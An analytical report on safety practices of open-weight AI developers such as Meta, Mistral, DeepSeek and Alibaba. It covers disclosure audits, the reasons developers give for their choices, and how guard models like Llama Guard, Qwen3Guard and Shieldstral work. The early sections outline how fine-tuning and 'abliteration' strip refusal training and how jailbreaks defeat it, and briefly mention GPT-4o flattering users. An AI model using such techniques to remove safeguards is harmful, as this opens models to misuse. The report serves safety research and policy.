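# Why open-weight developers adopted cheap inference-time safeguards but not dangerous-capability evaluations or tamper resistance

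## The safeguards, the developers and the four explanations

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open-weight large language models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the more familiar term "open-source" because such releases often leave out the training data or the full code. A closed lab keeps the weights of its strongest models private and sells access through its own service.

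Several open-weight developers publish filters that run beside a model and catch harmful text, but few publish tests of whether the model could help with a biological or cyber attack. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports of sixteen widely used open models for *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and found no mention of training meant to survive later modification. The question is why developers adopted the filters but largely passed over the other two practices.

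### What a developer gives up on release

A closed lab can see how people use its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer that has published its weights can't see this kind of use, because the model runs on other people's machines.

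A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, because taking down its own copy would not have removed the copies other people had downloaded. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of that model a month.

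A hosted service can run every prompt and answer through a filter that users can't remove, but anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave the filter out. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that most people who download a model will never try to strip its safeguards. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everybody else. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals somebody has removed.

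### Five practices

A guard model is a separate, usually small, model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The software around the main model then blocks whatever the guard flags. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. Inference-time safeguards act while a model is in use and leave its weights unchanged. They include guard models and lists of forbidden keywords.

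Refusal training comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the answers they prefer. This training changes the model's weights, so every downloaded copy includes its effects. But fine-tuning, further training on a small new set of examples, can undo it within dozens of steps. Tse and colleagues note that an attacker can even get the refusal-trained model to write the harmful examples used to fine-tune it.

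Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. An attacker then can't recover that knowledge from the model, but can still train the model on it or supply it in the prompt. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the model's training compute, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Filters have sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological hazards in some experiments, but the version that OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss had little effect.

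A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help with severe harm or act outside human control. The obvious version of this test is too lenient for an open-weight model, since it measures the model with its refusals intact. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to run tampering evaluations as well, in which the developer deliberately modifies its own model for harm and measures what the modified model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise makes testing under malicious fine-tuning central to worst-case assessment. An evaluation gives the developer information, and any protection depends on what the developer does with it.

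Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard so hard to remove that an attacker needs something closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed many methods, but independent attackers have so far defeated the best of them within several hundred steps.

### Publishing a safeguard, running it, and shipping it

A developer that has "adopted" a safeguard may have published it as a tool for others to use, run it on its own hosted service, or included it in what every downloader gets.

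DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model that people had downloaded from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by the time *Nature* printed the peer-reviewed paper on it, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In a safety appendix to that paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes the filter on its official service. The system checks each user query against a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the query and R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with eleven written safety standards, and uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange.

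DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions of its own. The filter reduced the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%. Under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse, the share fell from 85.9% to 4.3%. These are the company's own figures, with an OpenAI model as judge, and part of the gain came from refusing far more often. The difference is still large, but DeepSeek runs the filter only on its own servers, so a person who downloads the weights gets R1 without it. The company published the full text of the review prompt, which is the core of the filter, and advised other firms that host R1 to build something similar.

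The five practices differ in whether they reach people who download the weights. Refusal training, data filtering and tamper-resistant training all change the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them. A guard model reaches only downloaders who install it, and even if a developer bundled one with the weights, it would be a default that anyone could switch off. Defaults matter to honest users but do much less against somebody who means harm. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the safety company Gray Swan, says in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a firm hosting an open model itself wants to know the model has "reasonable alignment built in".

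The lack of published results from a dangerous-capability evaluation is weak evidence that a developer never ran one. DeepSeek has tested its models internally for "frontier risks", according to a single unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. The article adds that Chinese companies do not announce such results.

### The developers

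Meta, the American owner of Facebook, is known in this field for its Llama models. It has a published safety framework, but Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that it had released its most advanced open models without any public assessment against that framework. They also found that Mistral, the leading French developer, offered input moderation but no further capability testing. DeepSeek is a Chinese start-up, and the Qwen team works inside Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) listed twelve companies with a frontier safety framework, a written policy on how the company will test and control its most capable models. The twelve included Meta but not Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

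Most of these companies are not purely open. Meta now offers both open and closed models. Alibaba has offered some of its Qwen-Max models only through its cloud service, and Mistral has sold some models without publishing their weights. Mistral's open releases can also carry conditions. The licence for Mistral Medium 3.5 has a revenue carve-out, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Mistral launched Large 4 in October 2026 and promised to release the weights at the end of the month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. DeepSeek comes closest to simply giving away the weights of its main models and selling hosted access to them.

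Six other developers serve as comparisons. OpenAI and Google mainly sell closed models but also release open ones, gpt-oss and Gemma. NVIDIA, which makes most of its money from chips, publishes the Nemotron models, and IBM publishes the Granite models for business use. Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese companies whose GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were among the strongest open models in a September 2026 survey by Mozilla.

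OpenAI and Z.ai matter most here because they are exceptions to the pattern. OpenAI published a tampering evaluation of gpt-oss. Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. This is an example of staged release, in which selected testers or users of a hosted service get a model first. The account of that release is partly Z.ai's description of itself, because it comes from Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation.

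### Four explanations

Perhaps developers adopted the safeguards that were cheap and separable. Separability is the degree to which a developer can add, remove or replace a safeguard without retraining the main model. A small team can build a guard model during the main training run, and the company can withdraw it without affecting the main model if it works badly. By contrast, a mistake in data filtering may be discovered only at the end of a long and costly run, and tamper-resistant training tends to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. This explanation is a hypothesis about motive. The sources provide the facts behind it but do not claim that it was the cause.

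Developers may instead choose safeguards for their compatibility with openness, accepting those that leave the downloader free and resisting those that do not. Özcan and colleagues take a similar view when they complain that the field often treats openness as a goal in itself. Companies have defended openness in public. More than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a July 2026 letter that conceded open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that defenders need models they can inspect and adapt. Days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. The companies' letter is about prohibition, however, so we cannot infer from it what they think of tamper-resistant training.

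Another possible explanation is regulatory and reputational pressure, meaning that developers do what laws require and what critics can see. One of the eleven standards in DeepSeek's filter requires the reviewing model to check that answers comply with local policies, laws and regulations. This shows that DeepSeek had the law in mind when it wrote the filter, but not that it built the filter because of the law. Reputation may work in a similar way, and Kolter hopes that Gray Swan's public comparison of models will start a "race to the top" on safety.

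The last explanation is competition with closed labs. A company trying to catch up with richer rivals has reason to avoid anything that delays a release or weakens the model. Bengio and colleagues say that limiting certain capabilities can hinder commercial objectives. They give the example of coding, a skill useful to both programmers and attackers. Özcan and colleagues say that commercial pressure and ideology should no longer decide what gets released.

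The table shows what we would expect to find if each explanation alone accounted for which safeguards developers adopted. We inferred the entries from the explanations, so they are not findings.

| Explanation | Guard models | Refusal training | Pretraining data filtering | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tamper-resistant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost and separability | Yes, early and widely | Yes, as part of ordinary post-training | Late or partial: cheap to run, costly to get wrong | Automated tests yes; expert and tampering tests seldom | No |
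| Compatibility with openness | Yes, as an optional extra | Yes, while users can still remove it | Little: it takes knowledge away from every user | Yes: a test restricts nobody | No: it obstructs legitimate changes too |
| Regulatory and reputational pressure | Yes, where laws or critics target harmful output | Yes, for the same reason | Only where somebody asks for it | Yes, where laws or critics ask; otherwise seldom | Only where somebody asks for it |
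| Competition with closed labs | Yes: business customers want them | Yes, until refusals annoy users | Only where it costs no useful skill | Seldom, if tests delay release | No: it weakens the model or hampers customisation |

Nearly every developer in the table has adopted guard models but not tamper-resistant training, and all four explanations fit that pattern about equally well. The middle columns separate them better. Openness has particular trouble explaining the lack of evaluations, because a developer can test a model as harshly as it likes and still publish every weight. Differences between companies and countries should also help. If pressure is the reason, practice should change when a law or a scandal arrives, and if competition is, companies with a secure closed-model business should test their open models more.

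### Two rivals

All four explanations assume that developers chose not to adopt measures that were worth adopting, which may be wrong. Casper and colleagues offer three readings of the gaps they found in developers' reports: developers do not use these techniques, they use them without saying so, or effective methods remain underdeveloped. Bengio and colleagues support the third reading when they call technical mitigations for open-weight models "immature". If immaturity is the whole explanation, the lack of tamper-resistant training needs little further explaining, since a company would not need a special motive to decline a method that fails. Immaturity explains the lack of evaluations much less well, because OpenAI's tampering evaluation of gpt-oss shows that they can be done, however imperfectly. Motive may also be part of why the methods are immature. Casper and colleagues say that private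 companies have limited incentives to research robust safeguards for open models, and methods that few companies fund may well stay immature.

The other rival explanation concerns what a result can oblige a developer to do. When a filter flags a prompt, the service declines one request. When an evaluation finds a dangerous capability, the developer may have to hold back the whole model. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, a developer suspends or postpones release whenever a model crosses a red line, their term for an unacceptable outcome such as serious help with a biological attack. A company can avoid having to decide whether to hold back a model by not running the evaluation, or can make that decision without outside scrutiny by running it in private.

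No source cited here shows a developer reasoning this way, so the idea remains a hypothesis, but it can be tested. If it is right, companies would avoid or conceal even cheap evaluations, and they would test more openly once staged release gave them an option between publishing the weights and shelving the model. DeepSeek's reported private testing is consistent with this, but ordinary secrecy would explain it just as well.

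## What developers' published documents report

A disclosure audit is a systematic count of what developers' published documents contain about safety work. Casper and colleagues carried out one of the three audits relevant to open-weight models. RAND, an American research institute, published another in May 2026, and SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published the third that October. All three found that developers seldom report demanding safety tests. But they counted such different things that their percentages can't be compared, and none was designed to count guard models.

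### Ten popular language models

Casper and colleagues used Hugging Face download figures for 15 October 2025 to select the ten organisations with the most all-time downloads among those that had released a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) during 2025. They then chose each organisation's most downloaded model. Where several sizes of a model shared one technical report, as with Alibaba's Qwen3, they treated the family as one entry.

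For each entry, they read the technical report or model card that described the model at its release. They looked for five techniques and recorded how much space the developer gave to each: no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper. They counted only safety work, so a developer that had cleaned its training data just to improve quality got no credit.

None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing where a modified model came from. The table gives the results for the other two techniques.

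| Model | Developer | Safety-related data curation | Tampering evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
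| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML, a Chinese university group | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten developers report some safety-related data curation. Fewer probably report filtering pretraining data, because some of the paragraph-length accounts describe safety fine-tuning later in training. The scale also measures the length of each account, so IBM's dedicated section does not necessarily describe a better filter than Alibaba's few sentences.

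OpenAI is the only developer in the table that reported tampering evaluations, in a separate paper on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release.

DeepSeek-R1's row in the table is blank for all five techniques, although the peer-reviewed paper on R1 has an appendix on the company's filter and jailbreak tests. The row is blank because Casper and colleagues counted only techniques with special relevance to open weights. They left out ordinary refusal training, content filters, and tests based only on a model's inputs and outputs. Most dangerous-capability evaluations are tests of that last kind, so a developer could publish a thorough one and still have a blank row.

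Casper and colleagues mention guard models only in a footnote, where they note that several of these organisations have published them and give Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA as examples. None of these three companies reported tamper-resistant training or a tampering evaluation. The contrast between easily added filters and harder safeguards therefore exists within single companies, so it can't come only from some developers being more careful than others.

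The same researchers also read the documents for six image and video models, most of which they chose because people often use them to make deepfakes. The documents for two, FLUX and Alibaba's Wan, include one to three sentences on safety-related data curation. The documents for the other four mention none of the five techniques.

Neither Meta nor Mistral is among the ten organisations, so the evidence for them is still what Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025. The table is also partly out of date. Z.ai did not mention staged release for GLM-4.5, but it later gave vetted partners early access to GLM-5.3.

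### How many models come with test results

The RAND review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), covers more models and a later period. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues examined 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. They argue that developers and researchers designed existing evaluation practices largely for closed models, and that these practices miss risks that come with publishing weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" instead, with four criteria (PE1 to PE4). Only one family met all four, and most met none.

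Most of the 37 families (at least 19) met none of the four criteria and one met all of them, so at most 17 met only some. RAND's summary does not name the family that met all four or say what the criteria are, so we can't determine from the totals which tests developers skip most often.

RAND published the criteria on 4 May 2026, after every model in the sample had come out, so the result should also not be read as a failure to follow known rules. The review measures how far developers' practice is from what these researchers think good practice would be. Stephen Casper is an author of both this review and the audit of ten models, so the two are not fully independent. Still, the RAND sample has almost four times as many model families and runs six months later, and the gap had not closed.

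In a broader count, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). For nine releases (1.1%), the result was available at or before launch.

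SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 had some disclosure but no matched result. Their developers may have made only a general statement about safety, but this is a guess.

Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the method in more detail. SemiAnalysis recorded the launch date, licence and weight availability of the 741 product models and 116 research models in its sample, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. A disclosure counted only if it contained a number or a substantive conclusion about a topic such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A company's statement that it had trained or evaluated a model for safety did not count.

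One toxicity score would be enough to satisfy this rule, but SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to the other sizes and versions of that model. This must lower the 3.6% figure, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion. Each of the 31 results would have to cover about fourteen releases for even half of the 857 releases to have one.

Of the 31 results, 22 appeared only after launch. Timing matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't recall weights it has published. DeepSeek's appendix on R1, for example, was published when the model was already in wide use. However, developers may have run some of these tests before launch and published the results later.

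SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model (one near the leading edge in ability) with published dangerous-capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is the most direct evidence in the three audits about dangerous-capability evaluations at DeepSeek and Alibaba. It does not rule out partial testing, because a company that had published only cyber tests would not meet the standard of covering all three risks.

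### Three percentages that can't be compared

The main results work out at 10% for tampering evaluations in the audit of ten models, 2.7% for full marks in the RAND review and 3.6% for SemiAnalysis. These percentages are not estimates of the same quantity.

| | Casper and colleagues | Paskov and colleagues | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Most downloaded model or family from each of ten organisations | 37 open-weight model families | 857 releases by nine Chinese companies |
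| Period | 2025, to mid-October | January 2025 to April 2026 | 2021 to 15 September 2026 |
| What counts | Any mention of a technique as safety work | Meeting criteria that the reviewers proposed | A specific safety result for that exact model |
| Result | Tampering evaluations 1 of 10; tamper-resistant training 0 of 10 | All four criteria 1 of 37 | Any result 31 of 857; at or before launch 9 of 857 |

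Counting model families rather than individual releases can change a result a great deal. Qwen3 comes in several sizes, including versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. If Alibaba had published a safety result for the largest of these three but not the other two, Casper and colleagues would have recorded one family with a disclosure, and SemiAnalysis would have recorded one release out of three. Companies also name and divide their models differently, so SemiAnalysis warned readers not to turn its company percentages into a safety ranking, Arab 48 reports.

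SemiAnalysis noted which models had public weights, but the 3.6% covers its whole sample, so it is not a rate for open-weight models. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some major launches. Their percentage might also look low if someone counted every small variant they had released. The 3.6% therefore can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones.

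The table of ten models allows a small comparison under a single rule. All five American companies in the table mention safety-related data curation, while of the other five developers, only Alibaba does. Ten models are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the comparison covers only one practice.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of independent experts grades leading developers on their overall safety work. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above the C range, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. None of the three had published a safety framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud failed that category. The panel also assessed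 Meta, but Mistral is not among the companies that Asia Financial lists.

These grades combine six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A D is therefore weak evidence about any one of the five practices. The reviewers praised Chinese companies for labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, both of which Chinese rules require. They also judged these companies' basic accountability stronger than that of Western companies on some indicators.

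Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also records the dangerous-capability evaluations that companies have published, and its entry on Anthropic gives an idea of what a full disclosure contains. The entry lists biological tests that included virology questions and an attempt to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use. Anthropic also published human baselines and described testing "helpful-only" versions of the model, which don't refuse harmful requests. The entry cites twelve pages of a single system card, a long report that accompanies a model. The most generous category in the audit of ten models, a dedicated section or paper, could cover a disclosure this detailed or a much thinner one.

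Because the record tracks published evaluations, it has the same weakness as the audits. A company that tests in private gets no credit.

### When silence is evidence

A developer may do safety work that its published documents don't mention. Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer never used a technique, and SemiAnalysis makes the same point about private testing.

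DeepSeek's case gives the objection some force. According to Arab 48, a general document on the company's models and training describes safety evaluations, adversarial testing and internal risk management. The document also describes using automated filters and human review for some problems in the training data. SemiAnalysis would not count any of this, because it includes no result for a named model. The table of ten models doesn't reflect it either, and records no mention of safety-related data curation for R1. If the filters remove hazardous material, the table understates what DeepSeek does, but the company's description is too vague to tell whether they do.

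Published results can also be hard to find. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a critical commentary, cites a figure "buried in DeepSeek's technical papers" showing that its model's jailbreak rate was up to three times that of comparable models. CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, assessed fifteen DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in July 2025 but reported most of the results anonymously, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes CAICT security assessments of fifteen open-source coding models from the same three companies. Security testing of coding models is very different from testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, but an audit of the developers' own documents would miss it.

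*emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that Chinese companies do not test for dangerous capabilities before deployment. As an example, it says that DeepSeek did no "documented" safety testing before it published the weights of V3.2, a later model. But DeepSeek could have tested the model without documenting it. The unnamed source in the South China Morning Post, who described private tests for frontier risks at DeepSeek, contradicts the essay's claim, though one unnamed source is also weak evidence.

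How much we should infer from silence depends on how likely a developer would have been to report the work if it had done it. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone reads the documents, that a developer did the work. Let *r* be the probability that a developer who did the work would report it, and assume that nobody reports work they did not do. If the documents turn out to be silent, the probability that the developer did the work anyway is

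*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *p* is 50%. If developers report such work nine times out of ten, a blank entry lowers the probability to about 9%. If they report it only two times out of ten, a blank entry lowers it to about 44%. A blank entry in one column can therefore be stronger evidence that the work wasn't done than one in another.

A developer that had trained a model to resist tampering would have good reasons to announce it. Its researchers would get credit for progress on an unsolved problem, and the company could answer critics of open weights. Anyone could also check the claim by downloading the model and trying to fine-tune the safeguard away. So *r* is probably high for tamper-resistant training, and silence from all ten developers is fairly strong evidence that they did not use it.

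A worrying result from a dangerous-capability evaluation, by contrast, would invite demands to hold the model back, and the same South China Morning Post article reported that Chinese companies do not announce results of this kind. If *r* is low for these evaluations, the audits show only that developers rarely publish them and can't be used to estimate how often developers run them.

Interviews give more direct evidence of what developers do than published documents do. Center for China Analysis' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations around the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, concludes that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation. A company with that attitude seems unlikely to run many expensive tests that no regulator requires. This makes it somewhat more likely that developers who don't mention evaluations didn't run them, but a general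 impression from interviews can't show what any particular company did.

### Why the counts can't explain the pattern

The audits are good evidence that widely used open-weight models were released without reported tamper-resistant training and that their developers rarely published demanding evaluations. They are much weaker evidence that developers widely adopted filters, because they name only three examples, in a footnote. A proper test would count guard models and evaluations for the same companies under the same rule, which none of the three audits did.

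The counts are even weaker evidence of motive, because they don't include what a safeguard cost or whether a rival's release was imminent. SemiAnalysis reported that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and don't require frontier developers to assess risks from a model's capabilities or publish the results, according to The Indian Express. This is consistent with the pressure explanation, but it doesn't show that companies published so little because the law didn't require more. A company may have skipped a tampering evaluation because it found the test too expensive, feared a delay, or saw no reason to run a test that nobody had asked for, and its published document would look the same in each case.

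Comparing companies reveals little about why a developer runs tampering evaluations, because there is only one positive case, OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss. OpenAI is American, well funded and mainly sells closed models, and any of these traits could explain why it ran the tests. Google is also American and well funded, but Casper and colleagues found no tampering evaluation for Gemma 3. Unless Google ran one without reporting it, those two traits are not enough to explain OpenAI's decision.

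Changes over time would be more informative. A rise in disclosure soon after a new law or a public scandal would favour pressure over the other explanations. SemiAnalysis recorded a launch date for every model, so its data could in principle show such a rise among Chinese developers, but the headline figures combine almost six years of releases into one total.

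## How guard models work and what they cost

One of the four explanations is that developers adopted safeguards that were cheap and separable from the model. If that is right, guard models should be cheap to build, cheap to run and easy to detach, and developers have published enough about them to test this. Guards are cheap to build, but their running costs vary a great deal with how a deployer sets them up. Refusal training complicates the explanation, because developers adopted it widely even though nobody can detach it.

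### What Meta borrowed and what it built

Companies were filtering text automatically before they had chatbots to protect. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective to help websites find abusive comments. It estimates the probability that a comment has traits such as being toxic, insulting or threatening. OpenAI's moderation endpoint scores text against eleven categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. Both are hosted services, so a customer sends text to the provider and gets scores back.

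*Llama Guard*, a paper by Meta researchers (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), gives four reasons why such tools were inadequate for chatbots. They did not distinguish a user's request from a model's answer, and each enforced one fixed policy. Customers could use them only through an API and so could not fine-tune them. They also ran on small models that were less capable than newer ones. Relying on an API is especially awkward for an open-weight developer, whose users run the model on their own machines and may not want to send every conversation to another company.

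Meta based its six harm categories on risks that other developers commonly considered, and took its prompts from a public Anthropic dataset of people trying to draw harmful answers out of a model. It kept only the first message of each conversation and had an internal version of Llama write new answers, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, staff who attack the company's own models, then labelled all 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers.

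Meta built the guard by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps, or about one pass through the training data, on one machine with eight A100 chips. The red team's time was probably the main expense. Meta got the concept and some of the data from others, including closed labs, and supplied the labels, the design and a model that anyone could download.

### Llama Guard: a list of harms in the prompt

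Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to judge whether the user's or the assistant's messages in a conversation are safe. Each request contains an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the numbers of the violated categories on a second line. Software can also use the probability of the first word as a score, which lets a deployer choose how strict to be.

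Because the categories are in the prompt, a deployer can remove or reword them without retraining the guard. Meta taught the guard to judge by the list it was given. In some training examples, Meta deleted categories that the text had not violated. In others, it deleted every violated category and changed the label to "safe".

Meta measured the results itself, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. A perfect guard would score 1. On prompts from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945, OpenAI's tool 0.764 and Perspective 0.728. But Meta had labelled that set under its own categories, some of which the other tools lacked. On OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI's tool scored 0.856 and Llama Guard 0.847. When Meta added a few examples per category to the prompt, Llama Guard's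 score rose to 0.872, a good result for such a small training run.

The training data had far more examples of some harms than others. Of the 13,997 prompts, 3,915 were about criminal planning and only 166 were about weapons, a category that includes biological and chemical weapons as well as guns and explosives.

### Qwen3Guard: a third label and a running verdict

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, identifies two problems with earlier guards. A simple safe-or-unsafe label doesn't suit applications with different standards for what is unsafe, and a guard that needs the complete answer can't stop harmful text as it appears to the user. The generative version of Qwen3Guard addresses the first problem, and the streaming version addresses the second.

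The generative version works much like Llama Guard but adds a "controversial" label, which a deployer can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Few examples came with that label, so the team used two models to assign it. It split the training data in half and trained both models on the first half, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples to make one strict and the other lenient. Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked text as controversial where the models disagreed. It then repeated the process with the halves swapped.

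The streaming version attaches two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. One classifies the user's prompt, and the other classifies each token (a word or piece of a word) as the main model produces it. Training them required labels showing where in an answer the harm begins, which people find hard to agree on. The team therefore cut unsafe answers off after each token and had several models continue them. If at least 85% of the continuations from some point were unsafe or controversial, a larger Qwen model checked whether the text up to that point was already unsafe. The team labeled the first token that met both conditions as the start of the harm. The guard flags an answer only after two consecutive bad tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't stop it.

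The team found that streaming lowers accuracy by about two points on average. People marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. The guard did worse on the long, untidy reasoning that some models write before answering.

Qwen3Guard used far more data than Llama Guard, over 1.19 million samples, but much of the work was automated. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated them with a Qwen base model without that training. Other Qwen models voted on the labels, and the team checked the votes against a small set that people had labelled. A company that already owns large models can make a guard this way without hiring many annotators.

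One of Qwen3Guard's categories is politically sensitive topics, which the team defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. On the team's own Chinese test of such prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6, compared with 48.3 for the best rival and 18.9 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. Alibaba probably built this category so carefully because of China's content-filtering requirements, though the technical report does not give a motive.

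### Shieldstral: the policy as a question

Mistral came to guard models late, releasing Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard for text and images, in August 2026. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single list of harms suits every product, since the same text may be fine in a cybersecurity tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. The deployer therefore writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and adds an instruction on how strict to be.

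The guard produces one token. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and Shieldstral's software looks only at the scores for "yes" and "no", here *z*<sub>yes</sub> and *z*<sub>no</sub>. It turns them into a probability:

score = exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>no</sub>)).

The score ignores every token except "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, "no" 20% and everything else the remaining 20%, the score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The default threshold flags anything above 0.5, and the deployer can change it. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* gives the example of a request for a scary story about monsters that eat people, judged for a children's education site. The request scores 0.531, so the default threshold flags it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through.

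A guard model that accepts any policy must distinguish between similar policies. To train Shieldstral to do this, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless passages so that each broke one policy but not a closely related one, and combined these with public safety data. It used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small additions to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. It then merged two of the resulting versions with the ordinary instruction-following model. Like Qwen3Guard, Shieldstral was developed largely with existing models.

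### The same guard, four different scores

Other developers' guards include IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, compares Shieldstral with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. The table gives some of the results, all measured by Mistral, as F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high.

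| Test | Shieldstral (3B) | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (4B) | Llama Guard 4 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 51.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 81.4 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 73.9 |
| WildGuardTest, answers | 80.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 66.8 |
| Aegis v2, answers | 87.2 | 75.2 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 64.7 |
| RTP-LX, prompts in many languages | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 | 86.1 | 43.9 |

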